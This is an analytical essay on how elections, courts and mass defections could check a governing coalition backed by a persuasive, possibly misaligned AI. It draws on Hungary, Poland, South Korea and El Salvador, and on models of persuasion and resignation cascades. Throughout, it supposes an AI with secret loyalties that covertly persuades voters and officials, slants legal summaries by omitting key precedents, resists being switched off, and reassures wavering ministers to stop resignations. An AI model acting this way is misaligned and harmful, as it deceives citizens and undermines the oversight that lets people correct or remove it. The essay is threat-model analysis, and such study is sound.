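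A government whose AI could prepare many legal defences at once would be much less stretched by lawsuits against its new measures. Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, argued that haste favours the opposition, using the Transportation Department's plan to "flood the zone" with rules as its example. If shipping companies, truckers and airlines each sue over a different rule in the same month, the department has to defend three cases while each opponent fights only one. This is a good point about a department with human lawyers, especially one that had lost more than 100 attorneys in a year. Even if an AI prepared the defences, the judges would still have three cases to hear, and a measure already in force would stay in force in the meantime unless a court suspended it.

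Equal access to AI could still help the coalition more than its opponents. Suppose the coalition needs 18 months, half of it for desk work, while its opponents need 12 months to discover the problem, persuade enough people and win in court. Without AI, the opponents finish six months earlier. If they spend nine of their 12 months waiting for hearings and changing people's minds, and AI makes the remaining work instant for both sides, each side needs nine months and the opponents lose their lead.

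The result changes if the opponents' main difficulty is working out what is happening, as it might well be with a hidden AI. If investigation takes nine of their 12 months, making it instant would cut their total to three months, and they would finish six months before the coalition instead of at the same time. But faster investigation helps only if the evidence exists where the opponents can look, and the most useful evidence might be in officials' private conversations with their assistants.

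But opponents may not get equal access. Forethought gives several reasons why only a few people or companies could end up with the best systems. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can compete at the frontier. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release those with dangerous abilities. Heads of state and company executives could demand unrestricted versions for themselves, citing security or productivity. If AI progress sped up, a delay of a few months could leave opposition lawyers with a much weaker system than the government's.

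An AI could also create the inequality itself. Forethought describes systems with secret loyalties, which would help one person fully while deliberately doing poor work for everyone else or giving that person's rivals bad advice. Forethought's report is mainly about AI that serves a human plotter, but a misaligned AI could help its coalition and undermine its opponents in the same way.

Forethought recommends sharing powerful AI widely, including with legislatures and oversight bodies, so that different groups can check each other. This is sensible protection against a president who keeps the best system to himself, but it could backfire if the AI is misaligned, because it would have more people to mislead. Forethought's advice to buy military AI from several independent developers would suit this case better if parliaments, courts and opposition parties also followed it for the AI they use.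 They would need to do so early, since a coalition that controlled public contracts could decide which systems they were allowed to use.

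## How long elections could still remove the coalition

Judges and investigators can act only after somebody has found something wrong, but voters can vote out a government because hospital queues are too long. An election could therefore end an AI-backed coalition even if nobody had discovered the AI. In the invented country, however, voters have to wait 48 months for an election.

### The election clock

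National terms range from two years for the US House of Representatives to six for Mexico's president, and most last four or five. A government that has just won an election has the whole term ahead of it. One that forms between elections, by winning over members of other parties, has only the rest of the current term, which is half a term on average if the timing is random.

Some countries let voters or legislators act sooner. American voters can give the president's opponents control of Congress after two years, though the president stays in office. Venezuela's constitution allows a recall vote halfway through a presidential term. Chávez survived one in 2004, and the authorities blocked another in 2016. Parliaments can usually vote out a government at any time, but in Germany, Spain and Hungary the majority must agree on a successor in the same vote. The invented coalition would lose its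 majority after twelve desertions, but under that rule its opponents would need a thirteenth to replace the prime minister.

Early elections mostly help the government, because in many parliamentary systems the prime minister decides when to call one. Suppose the hypothetical coalition needs 60 months to consolidate its power, which normally leaves voters one real chance to remove it, at month 48. If the prime minister instead calls an election in month 20, while the coalition is popular, and wins, the next one is not due until month 68, after the coalition has consolidated its power. Voters' only real chance to remove it would then have come when they were least likely to do so. An assistant that talked to much of the electorate every day could help the prime minister pick the date.

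### What has to survive for a vote to work

To remove a government, voters need a serious rival on the ballot, an honest count, enough independent news to learn what the government has done, and an incumbent who leaves after losing. The Turkish authorities jailed a serious rival, Ekrem İmamoğlu. Venezuela did not have an honest count in July 2024. Opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from most of the country's voting machines, which showed their candidate winning by about two to one, but the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, and he began another term the following January. In the Gambia, the defeated incumbent left only after neighbouring states sent troops.

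A fair campaign would help, but voters can manage without one, as Hungary showed in April 2026.

### How Hungarians removed Orbán after sixteen years

Viktor Orbán's government had tilted the election in many ways short of falsifying the result. Observers led by ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring office, reported "no level playing field" (*Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, 2026). The authorities had redrawn more than a third of the constituencies in 2024, and recent amendments had removed the limits on campaign spending. Public television favoured the ruling party, Fidesz. Most members of the national election commission owed their seats to the governing parties, and its decisions on complaints mostly favoured Fidesz.

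But opposition candidates could campaign freely. The observers rated the voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and had few complaints about the counting. Higher bodies, up to the Constitutional Court, frequently overturned the captured commission's decisions on campaign rules and media coverage.

Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 53 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 39 percent and 52 seats. Several older opposition parties had stood aside to avoid splitting the vote, and turnout rose from about 70 percent in 2022 to 79 percent. Priebus (2026), a political scientist who studies democratic backsliding, credits grassroots campaigning and a centrist message about corruption, institutions and the economy. Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment also considers corruption a major reason for the result. *How Is Hungary's New Government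 Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes how independent journalists and civic groups exposed more and more of it in the year before the vote. Evidently they could still publish enough for voters to remove the government.

Orbán's own electoral system made his defeat worse. It gives a big bonus in seats to the largest party, which had usually been Fidesz. Such a bonus helps a ruler only while he keeps winning. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the 2026 result was almost a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats.

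The size of Tisza's majority mattered as much as its victory. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the constitution reserved about 35 subjects, including much of tax and family policy, for laws that need a two-thirds vote. Fidesz had also appointed officials to long terms, including some members of a Budget Council that could veto the state budget. The president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March. If Tisza had won 110 seats instead of 141, Fidesz's appointees could have forced another election within a year by blocking the budget, and voters might well have blamed the new government for the crisis.

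### What the new government has and has not undone

Tisza used its majority quickly. The state of emergency, which had let the government rule by decree, lapsed within days of Magyar taking office in May. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which bars Orbán from returning to the post. It also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civic groups. A much larger constitutional amendment in July ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, brought back an age limit that removed four constitutional judges, took away the Budget Council's veto and shortened the list of subjects that need a two-thirds vote. Parliament is also replacing the bodies that ran public broadcasting, and the German broadcaster DW reports that their successors will include representatives of journalists' organisations.

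Other parts of the old system will take longer to undo. A new agency is supposed to recover public assets that Fidesz's allies took, but Carothers expects this to be slow, partly because much of the corruption was legal. The decrees issued under the state of emergency had already become ordinary laws, so they stayed in force after it ended. Magyar has promised a new constitution after wide consultation. CMS's *Hungarian government proposes constitutional amendments*, a law firm's summary of the July changes, put the start of drafting in autumn 2026.

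The speed has worried people who wanted Orbán gone. Before parliament passed the July amendment, Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) welcomed some of the government's first steps but criticised the haste. Gizińska reports that Hungarian and international legal groups objected to removing a president through a one-off amendment, because any later government with two-thirds of the seats could do the same to officials it disliked. The amendment also limits members of parliament to twelve years, which will stop 22 of the 52 Fidesz members from standing again.

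These worries would be greater if an AI had backed the defeated government. A swing large enough to remove an entrenched coalition can give the next government the power to rewrite the constitution. If the new ministers used the same AI assistant as the old ones, it would have access to a stronger government even though its allies had lost office.

### Whether the ten-year limit still holds

V-Dem called reversal "close to impossible" after ten years, but by reversal it meant a return to the earlier level of democracy, and it is too early to tell whether Hungary will return to that level. The new government has enough votes for a full recovery, but that much power could also let it keep some of what it inherited.

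The election shows that voters can still remove a government after that long, even in a country that V-Dem had stopped classifying as a democracy years earlier.

Orbán's defeat offers little reassurance. Hungary belongs to the European Union, which had suspended part of its funding, and Orbán never jailed his main rival or falsified the count. He still won three elections under his own rules, in 2014, 2018 and 2022, before losing the fourth. A coalition that needed five years to entrench itself fully would have done so long before that defeat.

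### Poland's narrower victory

Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party in October 2023, after eight years in power. Opposition parties led by Donald Tusk won a comfortable majority, but they fell well short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. They also lacked the three-fifths needed to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice.

| | Poland, 2023 | Hungary, 2026 |
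|---|---|---|
| Outgoing party's time in office | 8 years | 16 years |
| New government's seats | 248 of 460 (54%) | 141 of 199 (71%) |
| Seats needed to amend the constitution | 307 | 133 |
| President from the old era | Kept his veto until his term ended in 2025 | Lost office in July 2026 through a constitutional amendment |

Tusk's government had less to repair than Magyar's but far less power to repair it. It was a coalition of several parties, whereas Tisza governs alone. The president's veto stalled many of the Polish government's attempts to reform the courts. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the presidency by 50.9 to 49.1 percent, so the veto stayed with an opponent of the government. Polish voters had removed Law and Justice from government and could again hold the people making decisions to account, but an AI whose allies still controlled the presidency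 would have kept a way to block laws that threatened it.

Poland also illustrates who has to act before a vote can succeed. In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) examined 69 declines that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023 (not the same 69 that Sato and colleagues used to study which institutions fall first). They recorded resistance by judges and civil servants, opposition politicians or rebels in the ruling party, peaceful and violent protesters, and foreign governments. They looked for combinations of resistance after which democracy usually survived.

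In the most reliable combination, judges or officials resisted while people protested peacefully, and either opposition politicians or foreign governments added pressure. This combination accounts for 20 of the 43 democracies that survived. In Poland, judges resisted, large crowds protested over abortion, European institutions applied pressure and the opposition parties cooperated. In another 15 cases, politicians preserved democracy without violence and without much help from institutions, as in South Korea in December 2016, when part of the president's own party voted to impeach her. Judges and officials succeeded alone in only two cases. In some of the rest, nobody resisted much, and the government was too weak or too uninterested to end democracy.

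The survival rate of 43 out of 69 looks much better than V-Dem's figures because Panzano and Tomini included smaller declines and counted unfinished ones as survivals. A single recorded event could also count as resistance, and weak governments may both attract more resistance and fall more often. Hungary counts as a failure because its democracy had broken down by 2023, when the data end. The results are still useful for judging a persuasive AI because no single kind of resistance was necessary for survival. An AI that won over the judges would still have to deal with protesters and politicians. But persuasion could reach all of them, since people who are content with a government don't protest against it or join a coalition to defeat it.

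### How many votes an AI could move

The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* discusses the best direct evidence, which comes from experiments where chatbots argued for election candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

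Even the larger effect would not have kept Orbán in office. Tisza beat Fidesz by 53.2 to 38.6 percent on the party lists, so Fidesz would have needed 7.3 percent of all voters to switch from Tisza to tie. If a chatbot had talked to every Tisza voter just before the election and persuaded one in ten to switch to Fidesz, Fidesz would have gained 5.3 points and still lost by about 48 to 44.

Nawrocki would have lost Poland's 2025 presidential election if 0.9 percent of voters had switched to his opponent. A chatbot that persuaded one in ten of the Nawrocki voters it talked to would have needed to reach fewer than one in five of his supporters to change the result.

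These calculations treat ten points on a scale as one vote in ten, which probably overstates the effect of persuasion, because people can warm to a candidate and still vote for their usual party. Both sides would also have chatbots, and about two-thirds of the effect in the experiments disappeared within a month. But the models tested were weaker than today's. In Hungary, ODIHR's observers saw many AI-generated videos from political actors, some of them warning of what an opposition victory would bring. The unpopular government still lost, although videos are a cruder tool than conversation.

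### What cheaper persuasion does to a ruler's strategy

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models where a ruler would want public opinion to end up, whereas experiments measure how far an AI can move it. In the simplest version, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period and needs the support of at least half the public. Its preferred policy can change at random from one period to the next. The elite gains *H* if it gets the policy it prefers, and it can pay to shift public support. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

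In the last period, the elite does nothing if it already has a majority. Otherwise it moves support exactly to 50 percent, as long as the cost is less than *H*. To put numbers on this, suppose that shifting support by a fraction *x* of the public costs *kx*². The furthest the elite will go is then

Δ = √(*H*/*k*).

With *H* = 1 and *k* = 100, the elite will pay for a shift of up to 10 points, so it gives up on a policy that only 35 percent support. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, cutting *k* to 25, the largest shift the elite will pay for doubles to 20 points, and it can win a majority for the same policy.

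In earlier periods the elite also plans for the next change in its own preferences. It therefore never pushes opinion further from an even split, and often moves it closer, because a divided public is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull".

A misaligned AI might not want this flexibility. If its main aim is to avoid being switched off, it will always want the public to oppose switching it off, and an evenly divided public would only be a risk. The second half of the model, in which two opposed elites take turns in power, fits this AI better. Each elite has a reason to push opinion so far to its own side that the other cannot afford to bring it back. With Δ at 20 points, a rival that wanted to switch the AI off would give up if more than 70 percent of the public opposed doing so. But if persuasion becomes cheap enough for both sides, the next government could reverse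 any majority, so the coalition would be secure only while its opponents lacked equally good persuasion.

The model also assumes that opinion stays where the elite puts it. The follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that most of the effect of one conversation had gone after about ten months, so an AI would have to keep talking to voters to hold its majority. It could still lose an election held during a lapse in contact.

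### Fair elections that persuasion wins

When a government cancels or rigs an election, people have something definite to resist. Volunteers can compare tallies, observers can publish a report, and crowds know which day to protest. But if the invented coalition wins because an AI has persuaded enough voters, its rivals are on the ballot, every vote counts once, and the result is what people chose, so a recount would only confirm it.

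This is a failure because voters would not know who was persuading them or for what purpose, and might have chosen differently if they had. Persuasion alone would not make it one, since every campaign tries to persuade, and a losing side that blames manipulation is often making excuses. Voters might also be right to prefer the coalition's cheap public services. They could still change their minds and vote the coalition out, but the chance that they will do so in time may be very small.

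Authorities have once annulled a national vote because of covert influence rather than problems with the count. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court validated the first round of the presidential election after a recount. Four days later it cancelled the whole election, after the release of intelligence reports about a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had come first. Romanians voted again in May 2025, and many thought the court had taken away their choice. The campaign had left traces on public platforms, but an AI that persuaded people in private conversations would leave most of its traces in its developer's logs. ODIHR's observers, who monitor broadcasters and social media, would not see them.

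### When the route lasts a full term

In the invented country, elections should remain a real threat to the coalition for all 48 months if it cannot change the length of its term, if officials it did not appoint count the votes, if the police would not help it ignore a defeat, and if its main rival stays out of jail and on the ballot. The coalition could redraw districts and dominate television, as Orbán did, and still lose if it became unpopular enough.

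Voters could lose the chance to remove the coalition before the first election if the AI won over the 22 opposition members the coalition needs for a two-thirds majority. Parliament could then amend the constitution to postpone the election or bar rivals. The coalition may not need those members, because in many countries an ordinary majority, which it already has with 112 votes, can replace the head of the election authority or change the rules on who may stand. Courts might strike down such laws, but that protection depends on the judges. A consolidation that takes 45 months, as in the earlier calculation where AI doubled the speed of half the work, would be complete three months before polling day.

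If consolidation takes 60 months instead, voters get an honest election at month 48. If the coalition wins, whether by persuasion or because people like its hospitals, it finishes consolidating a year later. The next election is three years after that, too late to remove it.

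## How long courts could still stop the coalition

A coalition that consolidates its power in 45 months never faces the voters at month 48. It cannot avoid the courts as easily, because somebody can sue on the day the government announces a measure. Judges can suspend a measure within days and rule on whether it is constitutional within weeks or months, though criminal trials can take years. But judges can act only when somebody brings them a dispute, and they have no police of their own, so a ruling works only if officials obey it.

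### How South Korea removed a president

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the evening of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. According to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court's verdict on him, he told commanders to break down the doors and drag the members out. Some members climbed over the fence to get in. The Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*).

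| Step | Date | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly votes to end martial law | 4 December 2024 | 157 minutes |
| Assembly impeaches Yoon, suspending his powers | 14 December 2024 | 11 days |
| Investigators arrest him | 15 January 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Constitutional Court removes him | 4 April 2025 | 4 months |
| Voters elect Lee Jae-myung | 3 June 2025 | 6 months |
| Trial court imposes a life sentence for insurrection | 19 February 2026 | 14 months |
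| Supreme Court upholds a seven-year sentence in another case | 9 July 2026 | 19 months |
| Appeal verdict on insurrection due | 26 January 2027 | Almost 26 months |

South Korea's Constitutional Court had barely enough judges to remove President Yoon. Three of its nine seats were empty when the crisis began (Won 2025, *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*). Removing a president takes six votes, so any one of the six remaining justices could have kept Yoon in office. If each justice had independently had a 10 percent chance of voting for him, the chance of removal would have been 53 percent with six justices and 96 percent with eight.

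The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president and refused to fill the seats, so the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed only two of the Assembly's three nominees. In February 2025 the court ruled unanimously that leaving out the third violated the Assembly's rights, but Choi still had not appointed that nominee when his time as acting president ended in March. The court could also act fast. After Han returned as acting president, he made two appointments in April, and the court suspended them eight days later.

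All eight justices voted to remove Yoon, and officials obeyed at once. The presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes, according to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025). Obedience had been less certain in January, when Yoon's guards blocked the first attempt to arrest him and his supporters stormed a courthouse.

The criminal trials came too late to affect who governed. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) counts ten cases against Yoon, eight of them unresolved at the start of December 2026. One concerns drones he allegedly sent over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December, an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). Long sentences may deter the next president and might deter an AI's human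 allies, but the threat of prison would not deter the AI itself.

South Korea is close to a best case for courts. Yoon declared martial law on television, and his opponents controlled the legislature that had to impeach him. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote against martial law to protesting citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. By the time the judges heard the case, other people had already stopped him. An AI-backed coalition would have its own majority in parliament and might never do anything so obviously illegal.

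### How Poland's ruling party captured a fast court

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges, who serve nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before losing an election, the old parliamentary majority filled five seats, including two that would become vacant only under the next parliament. Law and Justice, which won the election, had a fair complaint about those two appointments, but it tried to block all five.

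Szuleka, Wolny and Szwed (2016), in *The Constitutional Crisis in Poland 2015*, give a day-by-day calendar of what followed. The new parliament met on 12 November and annulled the elections of the five original judges on 25 November. On 30 November the Tribunal called on parliament to wait for a ruling. Parliament elected five other judges on 2 December, and President Andrzej Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but Duda never swore them in.

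Between November 2015 and July 2016, parliament also passed three laws on how the Tribunal worked. The Tribunal ruled on them 19, 72 and 10 days after publication, so slowness was not its main problem. It found at least part of each law unconstitutional. The December 2015 law required at least 13 judges for important cases, a two-thirds majority for rulings, and hearings in the order in which cases arrived. Only 12 judges were then hearing cases, because the Tribunal's president would not let the three disputed judges take part. The Tribunal refused to apply the law to itself and struck it down in March 2016. The government refused to publish the judgment, treating it as having no legal force.

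Foreign criticism did not change the outcome. In October 2016, the Council of Europe's *New Polish law on constitutional tribunal gives excessive power to parliament* (2016) reported that its legal experts had found the latest law incompatible with judicial independence. Two months later the Tribunal president's term ended, and a judge chosen by the new majority took over. Law and Justice had captured the Tribunal in 13 months with a friendly president and 51 percent of the seats in parliament, compared with the invented coalition's 56 percent.

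Control of the Tribunal was still disputed three years after Polish voters removed Law and Justice, the party that had captured it. In 2026 the new parliamentary majority elected judges, but Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, refused to receive their oaths. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes how some of these judges entered the building on 30 October amid protests, and how one of them suspended the Tribunal's president for 30 days.

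### How quickly a coalition could control the judges

El Salvador's legislature replaced the judges of the country's constitutional chamber in one day. On 1 May 2021, 64 of its 84 members voted to dismiss all five. The judges ruled the dismissal unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the building that night. Four months later the new judges decided that President Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which lawyers had long thought the constitution forbade. He won re-election in 2024.

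Governments can also force judges to retire. In 2012, Hungary lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of the judiciary. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against this after ten months, but by then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges never got their jobs back. When Poland tried something similar with its Supreme Court in 2018, the EU court issued an interim order within four months, and the judges were back at work within days. The interim order helped the Polish judges more than the final judgment helped the Hungarian ones.

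Suppose one term ends each year on the invented country's nine-member constitutional court. The coalition would fill four seats in its first 48 months, one short of a majority. But if an ordinary law can enlarge the court, the coalition can fill new seats as well as vacancies and reach a majority sooner.

| Seats filled through vacancies | New seats needed for a majority | Size of the enlarged court |
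|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 |

If the coalition added ten seats to the court in its first month, it would look like a takeover. It could instead wait three years, add four, and cite the court's workload as the reason. Orbán added four in his second year. The existing judges could strike down the enlargement before the new ones arrived, but the government could refuse to publish the ruling, as Poland's government did with rulings of its constitutional court in 2016.

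### Whether independent courts prevent breakdown

The best statistical evidence for courts comes from a 2020 paper by Boese, Edgell and colleagues. *Deterring Dictatorship* uses an earlier version of the V-Dem data and identifies 96 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Democracy broke down in 65 and survived in 19, and the other 12 were unresolved. The paper estimates how likely a democracy was to be in decline in a given year and how likely a declining democracy was to break down. It estimates the two together to correct for the fact that declining democracies are not a random sample.

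Democracies with stronger courts and legislatures were less likely to be in decline. Once a decline had started, only stronger courts were still clearly linked to a lower risk of breakdown. Boese and colleagues suggest that legislatures may already have lost their power by then, leaving the courts as democracy's "last line of defence".

That result is less encouraging for judges than it sounds. The measure of judicial strength combines how independent the courts are with whether the government obeys them and respects the constitution, so a high score may partly reflect a leader who was willing to be restrained. When Boese and colleagues split the measure into its components, the only judicial one clearly linked to avoiding a decline was the government's respect for the constitution. The result also rests on only 19 cases of survival, and a ruler who is close to ending democracy has usually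 weakened the courts already.

Despite these doubts, the result fits the case histories. Working courts seem to help, which gives rulers a good reason to attack them early, and they generally do. Judges and other officials seldom saved democracy alone in Panzano and Tomini's cases, so judges also need help.

### Whether persuading officials breaks any law

In the invented example, the committee chair asked for a summary, read it and killed a bill. Nobody bribed or threatened her, and the summary contained no false statement. A legislator may oppose a bill for any reason or none. A judge who knew all the facts might still have no unlawful act to rule on.

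Courts are unlikely to undo a law because its supporters read a slanted briefing, since the US Supreme Court would not undo even a law whose supporters had been bribed. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres of land cheaply to companies in which nearly all the members who voted for the sale had been promised shares. Voters removed many of those members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Court declined to examine the legislators' motives and ruled the cancellation unconstitutional.

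The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions, if this is likely to cause significant harm. If an assistant left out the best argument for a bill, a lawyer would have to prove that it had deceived its user and hadn't just written a mediocre summary. Winning the case would probably lead to a fine or the product's removal from the market. That would be very useful against a misaligned AI, but every vote the AI had influenced would still stand.

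Someone must also have the right to sue, which lawyers call standing. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally has to show a concrete injury of their own, and a voter who thinks an AI misled Congress would struggle to do so. Many European countries let certain officials and groups of legislators challenge a law without showing an injury. In Poland, two groups of members of parliament and the human rights commissioner challenged the new law on the Tribunal the day after its publication. But they objected to the law's content, and this kind of standing does not help if a persuaded majority passes a law that is constitutional on its face.

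Courts might still uncover the persuasion during an unrelated case, because they can force companies to hand over evidence. After news publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, a US court ordered the company in 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A court could similarly order a company to hand over an assistant's logs in a dispute over a contract or a data breach. But the plaintiffs' experts would be looking for evidence in their own case, and might not notice that the assistant's answers were slanted.

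Courts would have more to rule on once the coalition started to entrench itself. Enlarging a court, postponing an election or dismissing an official raises ordinary legal questions, and judges could block such measures without knowing about the AI. Courts would therefore check consolidation much more effectively than the persuasion that comes before it. To avoid being blocked, the AI could steer its allies towards steps that are harmful but lawful.

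### Too many measures, and judges who use the same AI

A government with an AI to draft its decrees could issue more than judges can review. Suppose the courts can hear ten urgent challenges a month and the coalition issues 30 measures a month that deserve a challenge. After a year, 240 challenges would be waiting, and a new one would take two years to reach a judge if the courts heard them in order. If the courts had worked twice as fast from the start, with AI or more staff, the backlog would be 120 cases and the wait six months.

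Judges normally avoid this by hearing the most important cases first, which would make a flood of trivial decrees fairly harmless. Poland's law of December 2015 would have taken that choice away from the Tribunal. An AI could also make important cases harder to recognise by spreading one change to the election rules over several dull regulations. In the United States, the Supreme Court restricted single federal judges' power to block a policy nationwide in June 2025, so opponents may now need several lawsuits to stop one measure.

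Some judges already use AI for legal research. If a judge asked the coalition's assistant whether parliament could enlarge the court, the assistant could list ten genuine precedents and omit the one that mattered most. The opposing lawyers should catch this, since finding the missing precedent is their job, but they might miss it too if they used the same assistant.

Judges also publish reasons for their decisions, so scholars and higher courts can spot the gap later. Emergency orders get less of this protection because judges write them quickly, sometimes with little explanation, and an order that wrongly lets a measure go ahead may do its damage before anyone appeals. A slanted assistant would therefore have the most influence over the courts' quickest remedy. In cases about the government's own powers, judges could avoid the problem by using a system from a different company than the government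 uses, or by using none.

### Automatic stays and fixed courts

An automatic stay would prevent a measure from taking effect until a court had reviewed it. Judges can already order something similar case by case. In March 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court told the president not to sign a law on EU borrowing, then let it go ahead less than a month later. An automatic stay would not depend on a judge noticing the danger in time. A 90-day stay would have been long enough for Poland's Tribunal to rule on each of the laws meant to weaken it.

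Opponents of any government could abuse such a rule by suing to cause delay. It could also protect the wrong people. Hungary's amendment of July 2026 removed four constitutional judges, and under an automatic stay, their own court would have ruled first on whether they had to leave. The rule would do least harm if it covered only a few subjects, such as the membership of courts, the election authority and the dates of elections, and if it expired after a fixed time. Officials would still have to obey it, but a minister who enforced a suspended decree would plainly be breaking the law, which would give judges a clear violation that persuasion alone does not.

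Countries can also act in advance to make their courts harder to capture. In December 2024 Germany wrote the number of constitutional judges and their 12-year terms into its constitution, so changing either now takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers of parliament. If one chamber fails to fill a vacancy, the other can fill it, which should prevent the kind of shortage of judges that nearly kept Yoon in office.

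Under rules like these, the hypothetical coalition's 112 votes would be too few to enlarge the court, and the next election would come before a fifth seat fell vacant. To control the court sooner, the coalition would need either 22 more votes in parliament or, after four years of vacancies, the support of one sitting judge whom the AI had persuaded.

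## How long defections could still break the coalition

The invented coalition would lose its majority if twelve of its 112 members of parliament deserted, which they could do on any day without waiting for an election or a court ruling. Police officers could also refuse to arrest an opposition leader, and clerks could refuse to certify a false count. Every ruler depends on thousands of such people. Most obey most of the time, but when they stop, they tend to stop together, so a government that looked secure can collapse within days.

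### Why refusals come in bursts

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, was privately telling associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution.

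Kuran's explanation is that people hide what they think. Each person has a private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, and a public one. When they choose what to say publicly, they weigh the rewards of being on each side, which grow with that side's support, against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore how much they would gain from a change of government, because one person's stand hardly affects whether it happens. So people who detest a government may support it in public until the opposition looks big enough to join. Those who dislike it most switch first, and each switch makes the next one easier.

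In one of Kuran's numerical examples, nobody openly opposes the government. If people believe that less than 20 percent of the public supports the opposition, the opposition shrinks to nothing. If they believe more than 20 percent does, it grows until everyone has joined. In another example, the tipping point is 50 percent and the opposition stops growing at 80 percent. The two countries look equally calm beforehand, although the first is much closer to a revolution.

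Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, which argues that people there had misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. In November 1989 Romania's Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader. A month later a crowd he had summoned began to jeer, and the next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter.

The theory is much better at explaining collapses than at predicting them, because nobody can see the hidden preferences until afterwards. A country may also be calm because people like its government. This could be true of an AI-backed coalition, since most of its supporters would have joined out of conviction, not fear, so it would start with less hidden opposition than Ceaușescu faced. That opposition would build up later, as supporters lost their enthusiasm but saw that everyone else still seemed content.

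### Coups as guesses about what others will do

Soldiers face a similar problem during a coup. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each officer therefore tries to do what they expect the others to do, a situation game theorists call a coordination game. According to a review on War on the Rocks, Singh rejects the usual comparisons of coups to battles or violent elections. The side with more guns or more friends can lose if its members do not know they are the majority.

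Plotters therefore try to make their victory seem inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army has joined them. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson, who studies AI and coups at Forethought, describes another trick from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and nobody objects.

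Governments can use the same method to defend themselves. In February 1981, Spanish officers held parliament at gunpoint while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned regional commanders during the evening, then appeared on television in uniform shortly after one in the morning to condemn the coup. The officers in parliament surrendered around noon.

By the same logic, the AI-backed coalition could survive even if most of its members wanted to leave, as long as each of them thought the rest were loyal.

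### How steadying one person can stop a cascade

*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives a ten-person example of how behaviour spreads, based on the work of the sociologist Mark Granovetter. The paper is about harmful conduct inside institutions, but the same arithmetic applies to resignations.

Suppose the coalition's cabinet has ten ministers. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must resign before that minister will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The health minister, whose threshold is 0, resigns over a scandal. The finance minister, whose threshold is 1, follows. Two ministers have now resigned, so the minister with a threshold of 2 does too, and the resignations continue until the whole cabinet has gone.

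Now suppose the AI notices that the finance minister is uneasy and reassures him, which raises his threshold from 1 to 2. The health minister still resigns, but no one is willing to go second. The cabinet loses one member instead of ten, and the coalition looks solid.

| What the AI does | Thresholds | Resignations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Steadies the minister with a threshold of 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
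| Steadies the finance minister | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
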